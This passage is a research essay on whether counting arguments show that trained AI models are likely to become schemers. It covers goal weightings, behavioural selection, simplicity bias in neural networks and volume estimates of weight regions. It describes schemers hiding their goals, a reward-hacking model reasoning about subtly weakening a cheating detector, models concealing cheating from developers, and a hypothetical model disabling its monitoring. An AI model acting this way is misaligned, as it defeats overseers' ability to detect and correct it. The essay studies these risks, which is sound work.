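In March 2024, Turner published a broader criticism, based on a memo inspired by a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay. He argued that the counting argument provides almost no evidence that ordinary language models will become schemers, but had shaped research and policy anyway. Some of the laws that lobbyists and researchers were requesting in Washington seemed to him to rest on unsound arguments. He also thought that fear of scheming had led people to neglect useful techniques. If a developer doesn't expect its models to scheme, it can rely more on experiments and use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems. Turner included his own theorems on power-seeking among the counting arguments he considered irrelevant.

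Turner still supported tests for scheming, and decisive action if anyone observed an AI system seeking power on its own. He limited his claim to models that learn to predict text and then receive light training from human feedback, and excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. Other researchers replied that long training on difficult tasks, with rewards for success, might well be the best way to build very capable AI. Turner agreed that such training could be a very bad idea, because training for agency may produce agency. His criticism is therefore less reassuring about today's agents, which developers train heavily by reinforcement learning, than about the chatbots of early 2024.

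### Are friendly goals rare under any weighting?

A counting argument has to weight the possibilities it counts, and a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay wondered what the counting adds once we have the weights. If a biased coin lands heads in 600 of 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can be confident that the bias is between 0.55 and 0.65. A defender of counting arguments replied that one multiplies the number of possibilities by their probabilities, and that every reasonable weighting he could think of gave most of the weight to goals that people would not want.

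The same issue came up in May 2026, in an online discussion of a post about Bertrand's puzzle. The post's author argued that when we count goals, we project complicated minds onto a simpler space, much as a map projects the globe onto paper. On some maps, Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. An objector replied that many weightings are possible, but almost none give a large share to minds that value human happiness. The author answered that this was a counting argument about counting arguments. To say that "almost none" of the weightings favour friendly goals, we need a weighting of weightings, and choosing one raises the same problem.

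The objector then made the narrower claim that some weightings are more natural than others, and that a natural one would not single out friendly goals without a lot of specific information about people. This is plausible for weightings that ignore how developers build AI systems, but developers do supply such information. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that models learn from a vast amount of human writing early in their development, so they have to understand concepts such as helpfulness and honesty. A model can understand honesty without wanting to be honest, but the essay argues that understanding such concepts early makes them more likely to shape its motives.

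The post gives a similar example from biology. Among all DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction produce legs. Yet intelligent animals with legs are common, because evolution does not draw sequences at random. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments about AI to the creationist claim that useful proteins are too rare to have evolved. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could modify one to get the other. Gyges argues that developers likewise start their search from the data and systems they already have, so they can study where the next step leads. This is a good reply to arguments that count all possible minds, but it is less reassuring about schemers, because a small step can still lead to a bad result. For example, the networks that Goldstein and colleagues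 deliberately spoiled were close to good ones.

The initial count may matter little, as the objector's own figures illustrate. He put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at about 1 in 10^9,999, but at perhaps 50% if it had been trained on human text and then trained further. He called these the first numbers that came to mind, and nearly all of the change came from his beliefs about training. The author thought that people who know so little about training should perhaps not give a precise probability. The objector asked whether the author would accept a bet that paid a billion dollars if superintelligence spared humanity and cost one cent if it didn't. Accepting would show only that the author puts the chance of survival above about one in 100 billion, which is compatible with having no precise estimate. By the end, the author agreed that counting provides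 some evidence, but that this evidence is weaker the further the count is from how developers train these systems.

### Which motives does training select?

More recent work starts from training instead of a list of possible goals. In their behavioural selection model, Mallen and Shlegeris ask which motives lead to actions that help those motives survive training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes a causal diagram that runs from a motive, through the actions it produces and the rewards they earn, to the motive's influence on the deployed system.

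The best-performing fitness-seekers (which want reward or influence for its own sake), schemers and kludges (mixes of narrower habits) all do equally well in training, so selection for behaviour cannot decide between them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls whatever does decide "implicit priors". Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single goal for all situations, which may help because training reinforces that goal more often. But a schemer also needs a mechanism for checking whether good behaviour still serves its long-term goal. If good behaviour always serves that goal during training, the mechanism is never useful and may disappear, which would leave a fitness-seeker. A commenter questioned how much a single goal helps, because "do well on tests" is a very small part of what a model must learn to do well on them.

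These priors replace the uniform weighting in the strict argument, and nobody has measured them either. But the newer approach identifies features of training that developers can study or change. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* gives the example of developers who train a model to report, in a separate episode with its own reward, whether it cheated on an earlier task. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode will confess, but one that cares about reward in all episodes may hide the cheating so that developers don't close the loophole, and it then loses the reward for honesty. This training therefore discourages the broader goal, unless the model confesses anyway to hide that goal.

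The essay estimates that near-future models that want reward have a 55% chance of caring only about the current episode, a 25% chance of caring about later episodes and protecting this goal from training, and a 20% chance of caring about later episodes without protecting the goal. It describes models that care about later episodes as essentially schemers. The percentages are judgements rather than calculations, but they depend on questions that researchers could answer with experiments, such as whether a model identifies with one conversation or with every copy of itself.

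The follow-up on the selection model also says that reflection and deliberation might influence motives more than selection in training does. It adds that AI systems with better memory and more contact with one another could develop new motives after deployment, much as culture has changed what people want.

### What tests of current models can tell

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment in current models as somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. If highly capable models consistently wanted reward for its own sake, this would be strong evidence against the strict version of the counting argument, because SGD would keep producing goals from a small class even though schemers could have almost any goal. However, the argument applies only to models that understand their training well enough to scheme and have good reason to do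 so. Current models may not meet these conditions, so their behaviour doesn't yet refute it.

There is also some weak evidence of broader aims. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* describes a model that researchers built to exploit flaws in its rewards. When someone asked it to write instructions for a program that detects such cheating, the model reasoned about how to weaken the program subtly, although nobody would use the program on that episode. Because the researchers built this model to study cheating, we can infer little from it about how often ordinary training produces such aims.

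Good behaviour is harder to interpret. One proposed test honestly offers a model full control over its own training in an isolated environment. A model that wants reward now should set its reward to the maximum, while a schemer has reason to hold back so that developers will deploy it. *From personas to intentions* warns that training may also improve a model's scores on alignment tests without changing its motives.

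The hazy version gives no exact probability to test, but evidence can still change how seriously we take it. Suppose we start with a 25% probability that a model is a schemer, a schemer has a 1 in 20 chance of giving itself away in each test, and a non-schemer never looks like a schemer. If the model passed ten independent tests, the probability would fall to about 17%. If a schemer could recognise every test and so never gave itself away, the probability would stay at 25%.

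## Counting weights instead of functions

Hubinger and Turner disagreed about scheming, but both thought that a counting argument about trained networks should count settings of the weights rather than functions. Experiments with simple functions show that choosing weights at random is very different from choosing a function at random.

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings lead to the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. For example, a single artificial neuron with two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, outputs 1 if ux + vy + b is above 0 and 0 otherwise. If u, v and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Two of the 16 possible functions of x and y are constant, so a random function is constant 12.5% of the time. But 16 of the 27 settings give a constant function, so random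 weights produce one 59% of the time. Eleven other functions have one setting each, and the last three, including "exclusive or", have none.

### Ten billion random networks

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured this effect in a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one binary output. Each possible function is a table with 2^7 = 128 rows, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions. The network has about 2,000 weights and can compute almost all of these functions. The researchers drew the weights at random and counted how often each table came up, in samples of up to ten billion draws. The overall pattern changed very little across the several weight distributions they tried.

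Some functions came up many times in ten billion draws. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be about 1 in 7 × 10^18. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, in which the second most common item is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. Here the r-th most common function has a probability of 1/(r × ln 2^128), or about 1/(88.7r).

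By this formula, the most common function accounts for 1.1% of the draws, the ten most common for 3.3% and the million most common for 16%. Half of all draws come from the most common 10^19 or so functions, which are only about one in 3 × 10^19 of the functions available.

The formula has no adjustable constants, so its close fit is impressive. But ten billion draws are too few to measure probabilities much below one in ten billion, which is what the formula predicts for about the 100 millionth most probable function. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, so most of that range is extrapolation.

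### Why the common functions are simple

The common functions had short descriptions. To explain this, Valle Pérez and colleagues use a bound from earlier work on other kinds of map, such as the one from an RNA sequence to its folded shape:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, K(f) is an estimate of its description length, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f.

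The bound holds because a common function can be described briefly. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights could in principle work out the probability of every function, then give short codewords to common functions and long ones to rare functions. A function with a probability of one in 1,000 would get a codeword of about 10 bits. That codeword and a description of the architecture together specify the function, and the architecture itself has a short description. Most tables with 128 rows need about 128 bits, so most of them must be rare.

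The bound only sets an upper limit on how likely a function is. It would still hold if all functions were equally likely, so it doesn't prove that a network is more likely to produce some functions than others. It also doesn't guarantee that a simple function is common. For example, "exclusive or" has a very short description, but the single neuron can't compute it. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite further results that functions produced by random draws usually have a probability close to the limit, but those results don't cover every simple function.

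No program can compute the shortest description of every object, so the researchers used substitutes, mainly Lempel-Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct phrases that a compression algorithm finds in the table. Every common function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. A function's probability was also related to the size of the smallest logical formula for it. In a larger test, the researchers drew 250 random settings of a four-layer image network and recorded how each one labelled 1,000 images. Simpler labellings were again more probable.

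A bias towards simple functions helps a network only if the function it has to learn is simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the seven-input network on part of a table and tested it on the remaining rows. It made more mistakes on more complex tables and did badly on random ones.

### Does training behave like a random draw?

SGD moves step by step from random starting weights rather than picking its final weights at random, so it might often reach a small region of good weights and miss a large region of bad ones.

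In a first comparison, Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their network on 118 of the 128 rows, which leaves 2^10 = 1,024 functions that fit. Two training methods found each function about as often as random sampling would, with some scatter. Plain SGD often failed to fit the rows, so they used variants of it. The match was much worse when they assumed a smaller spread for the random weights.

In a larger test, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, 2020) trained a network on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell even numbers from odd ones, stopped when it made no mistakes, and recorded its answers on 100 new digits. Two networks counted as having the same function if they gave the same 100 answers, so 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, functions were possible. They repeated the training a million times from different starting weights.

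The comparison required knowing how often random weights that fit the 10,000 digits would give each set of answers. Such weights are far too rare to find by guessing, so the researchers took a million samples from a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that exactly describes random networks with infinitely wide layers.

The two methods mostly found the same functions. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under each method, and the two probabilities for a given function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random samples. Average error on the new digits was 1.88% for training and 1.61% for random sampling. By contrast, only about one in 8 × 10^24 of the possible functions makes three mistakes or fewer.

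Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for clothing images, film reviews and radar data, and with several variants of SGD. Changing the architecture also had similar effects on random sampling and training. When they added a layer that keeps only the strongest signal from each small patch of a clothing image, the best function they had found became more likely under both.

They conclude that the architecture is the main reason networks generalise, and that the training method has a smaller effect. Their evidence is strongest for the functions that training finds often. A million runs are too few to measure how rarely training finds a very bad function, so they can only conjecture that the two methods still agree on such functions. The comparison also depends on treating a real network as if it were infinitely wide.

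### Guess and check

Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, avoided that approximation by drawing random weights until a network classified every training example correctly. With small training sets, the networks they found did about as well on new data as networks trained by SGD. The method is slow. If random networks computed random functions, fitting 16 examples with two possible labels would take 65,536 draws on average, and fitting 32 would take 4.3 billion.

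*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced part of this result to poor starting weights. Peleg and Hein used 16 examples to teach small networks to tell handwritten 0s from 7s, and collected 2,000 successful networks from SGD and 2,000 from guessing. With starting weights drawn between −1 and 1, as in Chiang et al., SGD got 83.6% of new digits right and guessing got 82.8%. With standard starting weights, which are smaller, SGD reached 96.3% but guessing did no better.

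Large weights make the network's outputs very confident, so once it gets all the examples right, its measured error is already close to zero. SGD then almost stops, and some examples remain close to the boundary between the two classes. Guessing isn't affected, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number changes how confident these networks are but not their answers.

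Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. Wider layers improved the networks that SGD found but made little difference to those found by guessing, so they attribute this benefit to SGD. More layers made both kinds of network worse by similar amounts, which they attribute to the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) reaches a different result about depth, proving that in a simplified model called matrix factorisation, guessing generalises better with more depth but worse with more width.

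The amount of training data may explain why experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) note that Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples, while a study that supported random sampling used many more. Pakman et al. tested the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes.

Guessing would be hopeless for training sets of that size, so they restricted each weight to −1 or 1 and used a method from physics to estimate how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights, so the number of possible settings has 22,866 digits. The method moves between settings by flipping a few weights at a time. Each time it reaches a combination of accuracies, it raises its estimate for that combination, which makes it less likely to return there. Once it visits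 all the combinations about equally often, the estimates show how common each one is.

Across three architectures and two sets of images, the advantage of SGD over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose functions that mislabel 20% of images have a million times as much weight as the correct function. Each fits 30 random examples with probability 0.8^30, about 0.1%, so after 30 examples the ones that remain still have more than 1,000 times the weight of the correct function. After 100 examples, they have only about 1/5,000 of its weight.

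*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) turns this reasoning into a theorem about uniformly random weights that fit the data. Suppose a small network with layers 10 units wide can explain the data, but we use one with layers 1,000 units wide. The large network has a million weights between each pair of adjacent layers. We can embed the small network in it by fixing only the 10,000 of these weights that lead into the small network's ten units, most of them close to zero. The other 99% can take any value, because they affect only units that the small network ignores. Each small network therefore has an enormous number of copies, and with enough data these outnumber the large networks that fit the examples but generalise badly.

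The number of examples this requires grows with the size of both the small network and the large one, but it can be much lower than an estimate based on counting all the weights. Earlier theorems of this kind mostly assumed that weights take a limited set of values. Madhow and Wang allow any value within a range, as well as some wrong labels. With wrong labels, the guaranteed error is roughly the share of wrong labels multiplied by the width of the network, so for layers 1,000 units wide, even 1% of wrong labels makes the guarantee worthless. The theorem also doesn't cover SGD, which may do better or worse than a random draw.

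### The volume around one trained network

Neither guessing nor trying every setting is practical for a language model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead start from a trained network and ask how far its weights can move before its behaviour changes.

They choose a random direction and move the weights along it until the network's predictions differ from the original ones by more than a small amount, usually an average Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits). The distance moved is the radius, in that direction, of the region of weights that give nearly the same predictions. Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the region's volume. They measure volume using the random distribution from which training starts, so the result is the probability that freshly drawn weights would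 fall inside the region. Ordinary volume would often be infinite, because some weights can change without limit and not affect the predictions, such as those attached to a pixel that is blank in every test image.

The volume is hard to estimate because it depends on the radius raised to the power of the number of weights. With 1,000 weights, a direction in which the radius is 10% longer contributes about 2.5 × 10^41 times as much. A few rare directions account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample almost always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose found that the simple estimate is typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude.

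They improve it by more often choosing flatter directions, in which weights can move further without changing behaviour, and then correcting for that choice. Adam, a common training algorithm, already records information that helps identify these directions. The larger of two estimates is normally closer to the truth, because the usual error is to be far too small. Large overestimates are rare: the estimates are correct on average and never negative, so each has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being over 1,000 times too large.

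For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), which is a 1 followed by 360 million zeros. This corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. Storing each weight as a 32-bit number would take less space, so this is not the shortest description of the model. They say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true values.

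Comparisons between networks are more informative than any single number. To produce a network that generalises poorly, the researchers trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights to fit its training data while doing badly on a separate "poison" set, much as Goldstein and colleagues had done. By the end of training, the poisoned network had a smaller volume than a normal one. The researchers could detect this difference using only ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike.

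Earlier in training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order reversed after about 30,000 steps, when the networks' results on new data also began to diverge sharply. Scherlis and Belrose explain that poisoning at first only slowed learning, and that volume tends to shrink as a network learns. A large volume can therefore mean that a network has learned a simple solution or that it has learned very little, so comparing volumes makes sense only for networks that fit the data about equally well.

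The method also measures only the region around one setting of the weights, so it misses other settings that compute the same function, such as those with the hidden units in a different order. Two networks with the same architecture have similar numbers of reordered copies, so these largely cancel when the networks are compared, but other settings that produce the same behaviour with quite different weights may not cancel.

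Scherlis and Belrose doubt that training samples exactly in proportion to volume. Within one region, SGD settles much faster along steep directions than along flat ones, so it doesn't spread evenly. They find it more plausible that the chance that training ends up in a region is proportional to the region's total volume. Their results are consistent with this but don't test it directly.

### Random policies and random rewards

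A similar difference arises for agents. Xu and Rivera score how goal-directed a policy is by dividing its probability under one way of sampling policies by its probability under another. For example, they take the probability of getting the policy by drawing a random reward function and solving for a good policy, then divide it by the policy's probability under uniform sampling. A score above 1 means the policy is more typical of an agent that maximises some reward.

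We can calculate the scores for the two-state environment from the count of rankings, with γ again at 0.5. A uniform draw gives each of the environment's four deterministic policies a 25% probability.

The rewards for the four transitions can also be drawn separately, each uniformly between 0 and 1. Switch, which always moves to the other state, earns b for moving from state 0 and c for moving from state 1. It is optimal when the reward for staying is at most the weighted average (2b + c)/3 in state 0 and (b + 2c)/3 in state 1. Averaging the product of these two limits over all b and c gives a probability of 31/108, or 28.7%, that Switch is optimal. The same kind of calculation gives 31/108 each for All-0 and All-1, which leaves 15/108, or 13.9%, for Stay.

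Xu and Rivera's third method assigns reward to only a few transitions. If just one transition, chosen at random, has a reward, Switch is optimal for two of the four possible transitions, because the agent has to return to its starting point before it can collect the reward again.

| Policy | Uniform policies | Random reward for every transition | Reward for one transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-0 | 25% | 28.7% | 25% |
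| All-1 | 25% | 28.7% | 25% |
| Stay | 25% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Switch | 25% | 28.7% | 50% |

Stay has a score of 0.56 in the second method and 0 in the third. It is rare because it requires the agent to stay in whichever state it is in, and if one state gives much more reward, the agent should move there. This agrees with the classifier that Xu and Rivera trained on larger environments, which also tended to give higher scores to policies that can reach more states.

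The score depends on which rewards the analyst considers likely. Switch scores 1.15 under the second method and 2 under the third. If rewards depended only on the state the agent enters, Switch would score 0, because the agent would always go to the better state.

Xu and Rivera looked for a similar difference inside language models. They trained versions of a model with 7 billion weights on mathematics problems, giving feedback on every token, on ten random tokens or on one. A classifier learned to tell these versions apart from their internal activity, and it still put them in the right order when the models had been trained on a different set of problems. This is evidence that the density of feedback affects a network's internal activity, but it doesn't show what goal the network has, or whether it has one.

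### What nobody has measured

No experiment has estimated how much of a large model's weight space leads to one goal rather than another. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help to detect scheming, but they haven't tested this.

Their method defines a region by behaviour on a fixed set of inputs. Suppose two models write the same answers to every prompt in that set, but one of them would disable its monitoring if it had the chance. The region around either model could include weights with the other's motive, because no prompt in the set distinguishes the two. Adding prompts that do would help, but researchers would first need a trained example of each kind. Even then, they would have measured only the regions around those two examples, not the total volume of all models with either motive.

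Even the total volume might not give the right probability, because developers first train a modern agent to predict text and then adjust it with rewards. The second stage starts from weights that already contain a lot of structure, and a goal that is rare among random weights may be common near those weights. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour, which would come very close to the probability that training produces it. Nobody has yet done this for a goal either.

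The evidence for simplicity bias also concerns functions, and a simple goal can require a complicated function. Winning at chess is a one-line goal, as in Van Roy's example, but a compression algorithm could barely shorten a table of the best moves. The table is simple when measured by the shortest program that generates it, because a short program could search every line of play. A network that does a fixed amount of computation for each move can't do that search, so it may need very many precisely set weights to approximate the result. A schemer's goal might likewise be short to state, but its share of the space of weights would also depend on the computations that scheming requires.
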